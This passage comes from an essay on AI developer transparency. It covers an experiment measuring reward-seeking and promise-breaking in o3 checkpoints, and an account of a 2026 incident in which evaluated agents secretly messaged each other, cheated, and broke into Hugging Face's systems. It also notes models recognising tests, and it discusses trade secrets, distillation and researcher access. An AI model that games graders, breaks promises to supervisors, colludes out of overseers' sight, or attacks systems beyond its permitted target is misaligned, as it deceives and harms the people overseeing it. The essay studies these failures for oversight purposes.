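ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The formula uses log odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and four checkpoints, the average gap trended upwards during training when the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

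The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column applies the same formula to the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
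| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The rise from 40% to 87% is a misleading measure of how much dishonesty increased. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about that often before it had seen any of the documents, while both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The more important change is that the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. By the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

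Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style of coding, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The method worked less well on a model they had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

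The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. A result of zero on an unfamiliar model might just mean that the documents were unconvincing. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used.

The study also did not test Apollo's prediction that warning signs can disappear before release, because the tendency was still rising at the late checkpoint. Someone with only that checkpoint could have measured the difference between 87% and 9%, but would have needed the earlier ones to show that the tendency had grown during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's blog, recommends looking for the problem during training as well as after deployment. This advice is reasonable, and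 an outsider could follow it with access to checkpoints and permission to train copies of them, without seeing o3's original training data.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real failure that can be used to test the argument. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model it did not plan to release. Agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June.

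| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
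| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own models and says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

For weeks, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed on 8 August that OpenAI's timeline began with a training run, and suspected that this explained what had gone wrong.

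OpenAI's August account partly supports that suspicion. The company reviewed its models' recorded reasoning and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which agents learned to work together.

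Training was only one of the causes OpenAI identified. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks caused much of the cheating. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses with customers. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A regulator could have required those safeguards without knowing what rewards were used in training.

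OpenAI also brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, largely with the help of AI, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The researchers took no payment and praised the OpenAI staff who helped them.

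Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and OpenAI removed some training details from their report to protect intellectual property. One researcher told them that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because it was out of scope. They also did not check OpenAI's separate report.

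The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how training contributed. Activity logs were enough to establish the agents' actions, but establishing the role of training requires training records. This makes the case a better example of the need to see techniques than the break-in alone. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the proposal included asking how an agent's motives arose from training.

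US Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI in September asking whether it had denied the investigators any information and why it had given them data from such a short period (Blumenthal, 2026). MINT Research reports that Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency services office on AI, called for outsiders to examine the training findings in depth. Because of the investigation's narrow scope, nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's explanation. The narrow scope doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding something, since the investigators had little time and the company was still working out what had happened.

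It is harder to say whether an outside assessment of the training run would have prevented the break-in. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that the growing misbehaviour during training "was not that hidden". But OpenAI found the trend after improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and an assessor in June wouldn't have known what to look for. A review of decisions might have done more. Without opening the training data, reviewers could have asked what happened after staff noticed the messages in May, and why they let the evaluation continue in June.

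### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of full access

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, that measures whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

That could be a large improvement, but Astra is also more likely to recognise a test. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo, which had early access to Astra, concluded that its own tests were of limited use. After the incident, OpenAI had said it was expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. If Astra was trained on tasks much like the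 new test, its perfect score is weaker evidence about how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. The training records could show whether it was trained on such tasks, but not how far that training carries over to other situations.

Even full access to training records may not be enough to explain a model's behavior. OpenAI could search its own records after the Hugging Face incident, but concluded only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to it. Højmark and colleagues could train copies of o3's checkpoints, but they did not know why the tendency to side with the grader grew less on two of their four main sets of coding tasks than on the other two.

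Knowing when a behaviour grew narrows the search for its cause, but many tasks and rewards act on a model at the same time. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint with one element changed. Testing 20 possible causes would take 20 runs, plus another 190 to test every pair in case two of them produce the behaviour only in combination. An inspector with full access to the records would face the same difficulty, usually with far less computing power.

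## When secrecy about techniques is justified

An inspector who studies a developer's training records may not find the cause of a behaviour, but may still learn much that a competitor, a hostile state or a thief would want to know. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but add that this makes AI systems harder for researchers and policymakers to study. People defend secrecy on the grounds that it rewards investment, slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, protects a national lead and keeps the weights safe from theft. Each argument concerns a different kind of disclosure, but people often use evidence for one to support another.

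### Trade secrets and the incentive to invest

xAI, which makes the Grok models, put the commercial case to a federal court in January 2026. It wanted to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that companies are unlikely to pay for new products if they can't protect the methods behind them. A good source of data gives a developer an edge only while its rivals don't use it. xAI says the same of the size of its datasets and the way it cleans them.

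Keeping techniques secret makes economic sense. Suppose a company spends $50 million testing 100 data sources and finds five that improve its model. A rival that learns which five worked can spend $2.5 million on those and skip the 95 failures.

AI companies also have few ways other than secrecy to protect their work. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI also comes from data selection, computing power and know-how that nobody could define in a patent application. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret loses its protection once it is published.

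The U.S. Code (2021) sets two main conditions for a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. Examining a released product is a lawful way to find something out, so the number of weights in an open-weight model can't be a trade secret, although the number for a closed model might be. The most important legal point in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) is that a company can more easily claim secrecy for a recipe than for a general description, because a rival can copy a product from its recipe. For example, a developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule that makes its filter good.

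States can set conditions for selling in their markets, and these may include disclosing trade secrets. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, which the US Constitution forbids the government to take without compensation. xAI relied on that ruling when it asked a court to block California's AI training data law, and the court refused. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by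 28 November.

Neither side has shown how much detailed disclosure would harm a company. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) argues that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business. But xAI published only a limited summary, which it says contains no trade secrets. That is evidence that vague summaries are harmless, but it is weak evidence about the effects of detailed ones.

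Secrets also leak when engineers change jobs. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing rivals and former employees. These suits can be hard to win. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

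### What openness cost Google and DeepSeek

Companies that published their methods provide better evidence than xAI's hypotheticals. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that architecture. Google had paid for the research behind one of its most serious competitors, but it remains a frontier developer.

DeepSeek described the architecture of its V3 model in December 2024 and the reinforcement learning behind R1 a month later. In July 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2, which closely followed V3's architecture and beat DeepSeek's models on several benchmarks. So publication helped a rival, but DeepSeek stayed in business, and R1 made the little-known company famous around the world.

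But a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's research, so the company had less need to recover the cost by selling access. It also kept its data sources secret, and data sources are what xAI most wants to protect. US agencies also accuse DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models, which would mean other companies bore some of its costs. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a developer can publish its architecture and training algorithm and stay competitive, but it is weak evidence about publishing data, or about a company whose investors expect it to earn back billions of dollars.

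R1 also gives a rough idea of how long a secret lasts. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid the full text of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on many benchmarks four months later. A few months' lead can be worth a great deal in this market, but it is a poor reason to keep a technique secret permanently.

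### The spread of dangerous capabilities

A technique can be dangerous to publish if it makes capable models much cheaper to train. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A method that made training three times as efficient would cut that to about $47 million, so more groups could afford the same capability, including some that would not bother with safeguards. Publishing only the amount of compute used would not lower anyone's costs.

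Some details about safeguards carry a similar risk. If a developer removes certain papers on pathogens from its training data, anyone with a list of those papers knows what to add back to an open-weight model. A full description of how a classifier recognises dangerous requests helps people word requests it will miss.

There is little evidence that publishing techniques has caused this kind of harm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That case concerned weights rather than a technique, and GPT-2 was far too weak to be much of a guide to current models. The argument for secrecy rests mainly on forecasts. But nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it, so the argument still justifies caution about the few techniques that would greatly reduce the cost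 of building a dangerous model or defeat its safeguards.

The need to keep techniques secret does not justify hiding what a company has learned about risk. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish general details of risks without undermining security, particularly when the same risks have already appeared in other models. They also think AI companies could be more transparent without harming security, privacy or competition.

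### Competition between the United States and China

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI secrets. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies made a more detailed accusation in September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

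The alleged method was distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN report, says the companies used proxy networks to get around restrictions on access from China. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese government rejects the accusations.

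The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development. If they are right, secrecy about techniques has done little to protect the American lead, because rivals copied the product that customers use. A distiller doesn't need details of the model's training data or compute, and would find the full text of its reasoning far more useful.

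Technical secrets can also leak through employees. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The case shows that people are willing to steal technical details, which is some evidence that the details are valuable.

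A better version of the national argument starts from the United States' restrictions on selling its most advanced AI chips to China. If American developers had five times as much compute as their Chinese rivals and methods twice as efficient, their effective lead would be tenfold. Publishing the methods would cut it to fivefold. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers were about to find the same methods themselves. American developers also benefit from reading what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish.

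This is a reasonable argument against publishing the most efficient methods, but not against sharing them with the US government, which can't protect a technological lead well without knowing what the lead consists of and how companies guard it.

### The security of weights and infrastructure

Someone who wants to steal a model's weights would want to know where the company stores them, which employees can access them and what its monitoring tends to miss, and almost none of this is about techniques. In September 2026, according to Egypt Independent, Google's threat intelligence group said that hackers were increasingly targeting proprietary models and source code. This shows that the threat is real, but not that hackers have benefited from anything a company disclosed.

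Training data is an exception, because an attacker can try to poison it by planting material online for crawlers to collect. Musser warns that even high-level information about how a company gathers data can help attackers target it. But Hattingh points out that outsiders need to know the sources to judge how exposed a model is. Both are right, so it would be sensible for companies to give exact crawling lists and schedules to security researchers and publish only broad categories.

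Complete secrecy can also make systems less secure. Bommasani and colleagues draw on computer security, where relying on attackers' ignorance has a poor record and researchers usually report a flaw privately so that the owner can fix it before it becomes public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from AI. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety classifiers and found ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing the same details before the repairs would have helped attackers.

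Even private access has risks. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warned that such access can expose trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It called for vetting researchers and limiting what they can reach. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes a more precise approach that about 40 experts worked on in May 2026. They drew up a matrix that rates risks such as stolen passwords and leaked commercial information as low, medium or high for each level of access, and matched the risks with protections such as separate roles and controlled test environments.

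### How other regulators receive secrets

Drug regulators have long dealt with companies that won't show their methods even to business partners. FDA's *SOPP 8301* describes the "master file", in which a manufacturer gives the agency confidential details of its facilities, processes or raw materials. Another company can rely on that file in its own application without seeing it. The FDA can therefore review the whole process while an ingredient supplier and a drug maker keep their secrets from each other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the agency also generally doesn't reveal that an application exists before it approves the drug.

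AI has similar supply chains. A contractor that sells reinforcement learning tasks to several developers could file the details of the tasks with a regulator once, and each developer could refer to the file.

The *Monsanto* case shows how such arrangements can go wrong. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data to register their products. Musser explains that, during a period when the law promised secrecy, the agency could not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without compensating the first company. The Court approved a system that required companies to take payment disputes to arbitration before going to court. A Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas had no such system, and a federal appeals court struck it down. Musser advises AI regulators to state at the outset which information they may later publish,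 and to give companies a way to claim compensation. Scholars disagree about whether the first step would be enough by itself.

One of the comments NTIA received pointed to finance, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York places a team inside every major bank in the city. What the examiners learn is confidential, and a bank can't publish their findings without permission. A bank can therefore show examiners its weaknesses without frightening its depositors, but the public has to trust examiners whose work it can't see. Evaluators inside AI companies face the same problem of public trust, including disputes over what they may publish.

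Giving secrets to a government doesn't remove the risk of theft. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. One office that held the training methods of every frontier developer would be an attractive target. Inspectors would reduce that risk if they read the records on each developer's own machines and left with only their conclusions.

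### Delay, ranges and summaries

Limiting the audience is only one way to reduce harm. Charnock and colleagues suggest several others for models that companies use internally, and these would also work for techniques. A developer could tell auditors and regulators immediately how a model relates to its other models, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish relative figures for its compute use and keep the raw numbers for a confidential report.

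Delayed publication works well for information that loses its commercial value quickly. If training across the field becomes about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then efficiency doubles in under five months, and a secret that doubles efficiency is worth much less after a year. But a report that arrives a year late can't help an official decide whether a company may release a model, so delayed publication has to be paired with prompt private reporting.

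Narrow ranges can preserve most of a number's usefulness. Suppose a model needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a year later an equally capable one needs 10²⁵. If companies report only the nearest power of ten below their figure, both models fall into the same band and readers can't see the sixfold improvement. If each band spans a factor of two, readers could tell that the improvement was between threefold and twelvefold. They could also usually tell which legal thresholds a model had crossed.

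Summaries are the hardest to get right, because a company can make one so general that it is useless. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California in the xAI case, compares the AB 2013 summary to an ingredient label and stresses that the law doesn't require companies to disclose datasets, algorithms or source code. That is a good answer to the objection that the law gives away recipes. But a label that said only "plants and water" would not help someone with a nut allergy. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, so an illustrator could not use it to learn whether OpenAI had copied a particular drawing.

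### Sorting six facts

To compare these methods, suppose a developer has trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training data includes an archive of medical journals that no rival has licensed, and the developer filtered out detailed work on pathogens. A new algorithm made the training twice as efficient. The developer also bought thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings, such as an office computer, where the model can practise. In some of them, the grader scored the model's written reasoning as well as its results.

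| Fact | Value to policy | Harm if published | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | High | Low | The public, within a factor of two; a regulator, exactly |
| Data sources | High | Medium | The public, for main sources; a regulator, for the full list |
| Data filtering | Medium | Medium to high | The public, for its purpose; government security testers, for details |
| New training algorithm | Low | High | A regulator, for the size of the gain only |
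| Reinforcement learning environments | Medium; high after an incident | High | Vetted evaluators, on the developer's machines |
| Whether training scored the written reasoning | High | Low | The public |

The ratings are judgements and could differ for another model. Compute has a low harm rating because a rival that learned the figure would know that the developer was efficient, but not how. Meta published the inputs for calculating Llama 3.1's compute, and Anthropic has published an upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models.

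If a developer published its list of data sources, a rival might outbid it for a medical archive when the licence expires. Trade-secret law exists to prevent this kind of loss, so it is a good reason for secrecy. The list could also help a publisher sue the developer over copied books, but that is a poor reason for secrecy because publishers have a legal right to sue. A regulator with the full list could answer authors' questions about particular works without publishing the rest.

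Developers should disclose different details about data filtering to the public and to government testers. Customers and researchers benefit from knowing that a developer tried to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and saying so reveals little. Government testers need the actual filtering rules to judge whether the filter worked, but the rules should not be public because someone could use them to undo it.

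The reinforcement learning environments are expensive to build, and a rival could train on them immediately. Publishing them would also spoil any that evaluators wanted to use as tests. But after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, investigators may need to see what the tasks rewarded. They could search the environments on the developer's machines and record their findings without taking copies. Encrypted evaluation may eventually allow some of these checks without showing evaluators the environments.

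The easiest of the six to disclose is whether the developer scored the model's written reasoning during training. Such scoring can teach a model to leave out the remarks that evaluators look for, so everyone who relies on those remarks needs to know about it. The answer is a yes or no, perhaps with the share of tasks affected, and would save a competitor almost no work.

The algorithm is the best candidate for secrecy. An official forecasting how quickly capabilities will spread needs to know that training became twice as efficient, but usually doesn't need to know how. Investigators would have to examine the algorithm, however, if they suspected it had caused a model to behave badly. And once other developers had found the same method, publishing it would do little further harm, so a regulator that agreed to keep it secret should also set a date to reconsider.

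## What access academic researchers lack and how to provide it

Regulators and vetted evaluators can learn facts that a company won't publish, but they are few, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing what they learn. Academic researchers are far more numerous, cover more subjects and publish their results. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released AI systems. For example, requests in languages with little training data could get past safeguards, and customers could remove safeguards through the companies' own fine-tuning services. Finding these flaws took little more than a customer account, but many other questions need deeper access.

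### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the system a researcher can see. With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

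Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, classify access by what the researcher does. Their five categories are sampling replies, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and "meta" access. Meta access covers training data, checkpoints, facts about the model, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Bucknall and Trager leave out usage logs. The table below lists these in a separate row because they raise their own privacy problems.

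| Access | What a researcher can do | Research it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies | Benchmarks, tests for bias, manual attempts to get past safeguards |
| Grey-box | See token probabilities or some internal signals | Measuring the model's confidence, attacks guided by probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples | Finding hidden skills, testing whether safeguards survive more training |
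| White-box | Read and change the weights and internal activity | Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour, automated searches for failures |
| Training data and records | Search the data, compare checkpoints, read the code | Tracing a problem to its source, finding leaked test questions or illegal material |
| Usage logs | Count and classify what people ask | Measuring real uses and how often safeguards fail |

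White-box research is possible without giving researchers a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which researchers can run any computation on a model but can't copy its weights. They say this allows every other white-box technique they list. A company whose only objection to white-box research is the risk of theft could therefore offer this arrangement, if it is secure.

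Outsiders can see a developer's techniques directly only if they have access to its training data and records. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, illustrates the value of this access with LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Researchers who audited the dataset found racist content and child sexual abuse material. Outside researchers could not have searched a closed developer's data in the same way.

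### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box audits fall short. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure or a deliberately planted trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient because testers can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. They can then choose changes that bring the model closer to failing. With black-box access, testers try a prompt, read the reply and guess what to try next.

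Black-box testers also struggle to study the parts of a system separately. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot doesn't answer a question, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused, or the website may have cut off the reply. The difference matters for safety because, if only the filter blocked the question, anyone who stole the model's weights could run the model without the filter and get an answer.

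*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests examine the system that people actually use, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. A researcher who studies only the weights may overlook the filters and instructions around them. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who consider queries useful but insufficient.

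The case for deeper access has grown stronger since 2023, when Bucknall and Trager found that researchers who evaluated models could do much of their work by sampling replies. One researcher told them there was "still lots of low-hanging fruit". But models such as Claude Mythos Preview now sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, which testers with only black-box access can't see.

### How access shapes research

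Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early 2023. Company researchers wrote 37, of which 26 used only their organisation's own models. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used only open models and five used only a company's interface. Across all 66 papers, five of the 15 on evaluation relied on a company's interface alone, compared with none of the 44 on making models behave as intended or explaining how they work.

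Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so their sample can't show how much safety research academics do. It is better evidence of how researchers with different levels of access work.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly in academia, said that access affected which projects they pursued. Some had dropped projects on skills that appeared only in the largest models, because the open models they could run were too weak. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they turned up abandoned projects that a count of published papers would miss.

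Missing facts about training can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had used reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer hadn't, so the explanation no longer held. Another research team declined to compare two groups of OpenAI models because it couldn't tell whether they differed only in their training to follow instructions. In both cases, a sentence or two from the developer would have solved the problem without giving anyone access to the model.

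### What academics lack in 2026

Most obviously, academic researchers lack the weights of the leading closed models. A November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for less capable models, and Anthropic had published none. Academics can study the internals of an open model and hope that the results also apply to closed ones, but they can't check this on Claude or Gemini without help from Anthropic or Google.

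Academics also rarely get access to closed base models, which haven't yet had most of their safety training. Comparing a base model with the finished product would show what post-training changed and how dangerous the model might be if someone removed its safeguards. That danger is a good reason to give access only to vetted researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest offering base models through an interface so that the weights stay with the company.

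Many closed developers already sold fine-tuning in 2024, but researchers wanted more control over it. A customer typically uploads examples and gets back a modified model. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies also explain what the service does to the model. Without that explanation, a researcher who finds that safeguards have weakened after fine-tuning can't tell whether the examples or the company's method was responsible.

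Experiments on closed models are hard to repeat because the models change. Google gave customers fixed versions of Gemini and announced when it would retire them, which helps until the retirement date. But the software around a model can also change. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI's and Google's image generators added words to people's prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. Researchers who used those products to measure bias in the model would also have measured the effect of the added words.

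Training data is the least accessible. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the leading closed developers gave researchers none. Researchers may not need a full copy, and Bucknall and Trager suggest letting them submit a limited number of queries to learn whether a given text is in the data. This would help evaluators check for leaked test questions, but it wouldn't help researchers look for problems nobody had thought of.

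Usage data has become somewhat more available. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that the developers they studied shared nothing about how people used their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published studies of their own logs, but outsiders still can't use the data to answer their own questions. Making the logs public would be wrong, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets.

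Researchers could instead ask people to donate their conversations, perhaps with a browser tool that collects them. This would give outsiders data that the company doesn't control. Harrington and Vermeulen note that data collected this way has proved more reliable than company data in social media research. However, volunteers probably differ from other users, and few people would donate a conversation about planning a crime.

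### The cost of doing the research

Even researchers with permission may be unable to afford the work. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Four GPUs aren't enough to load some open-weight models. Kimi K2 has about one trillion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 320 gigabytes, so a researcher would need 13 just to store the model. Training a model that reaches California's compute threshold would take four GPUs about 2,000 years at the chip speed assumed earlier.

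Black-box research can also be expensive. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in about 5% of conversations, and a researcher wants to measure the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of conversations needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the rate and *E* is the margin of error. With *p* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.01, this gives about 1,800 conversations. Comparing two models on 20 kinds of request would take 73,000. At 5,000 tokens each and $25 per million tokens, the bill would be about $9,000. A company could easily afford that, but a doctoral student might have to settle for a much less precise result.

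Unsurprisingly, academia alone produced only one of the notable models of 2025, though another five came from collaborations with industry. The gap is less lopsided over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, when Google produced 191 notable models and Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, produced 26 each, according to Stanford HAI. Universities don't need to match Google's output to study its models, but people who have never trained a large model may find it harder to know which records to ask for.

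Resources also differ greatly between universities. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the top tenth of US computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending near the bottom barely changed. Public computing programmes help, but about 71% of users of the national systems from 2014 to 2023 came from the most research-intensive universities. An access programme that gives everyone the same credits may therefore still favour researchers who already have engineers and grant staff.

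### How terms of service deter research

Safety researchers often try to make a model do what its developer forbids. To learn whether a chatbot will help someone write threats, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The company's monitoring software may not distinguish the researcher from a criminal, and can suspend either account.

Harrington and Vermeulen describe researchers who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would produce pictures that might infringe copyright. Midjourney closed several of their accounts without a refund. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Losing an account can also interrupt a researcher's other projects.

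Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that terms that prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can also discourage people from looking for flaws. Read broadly, a ban on automatic collection could cover the 73,000 conversations in the example above.

The legal danger is harder to assess. NTIA lists claims over copyright, contracts and circumventing a company's controls among the risks to researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, also lets companies sue. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break that law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. A researcher who sends forbidden prompts from an ordinary account has a good argument that this at most breaches a contract, though Harrington and Vermeulen discuss no court ruling that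 settles the question for AI.

Nobody has measured how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and coauthors based their account of the deterrent effect on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, who had reason to notice the problem. Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates were fairly low. Yet even rare suspensions can deter a student whose dissertation depends on one account. Longpre and coauthors also report that some researchers choose milder tests to stay out of trouble, which would leave the most serious flaws the least studied.

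### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who do good-faith research and follow published rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair and quick appeal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

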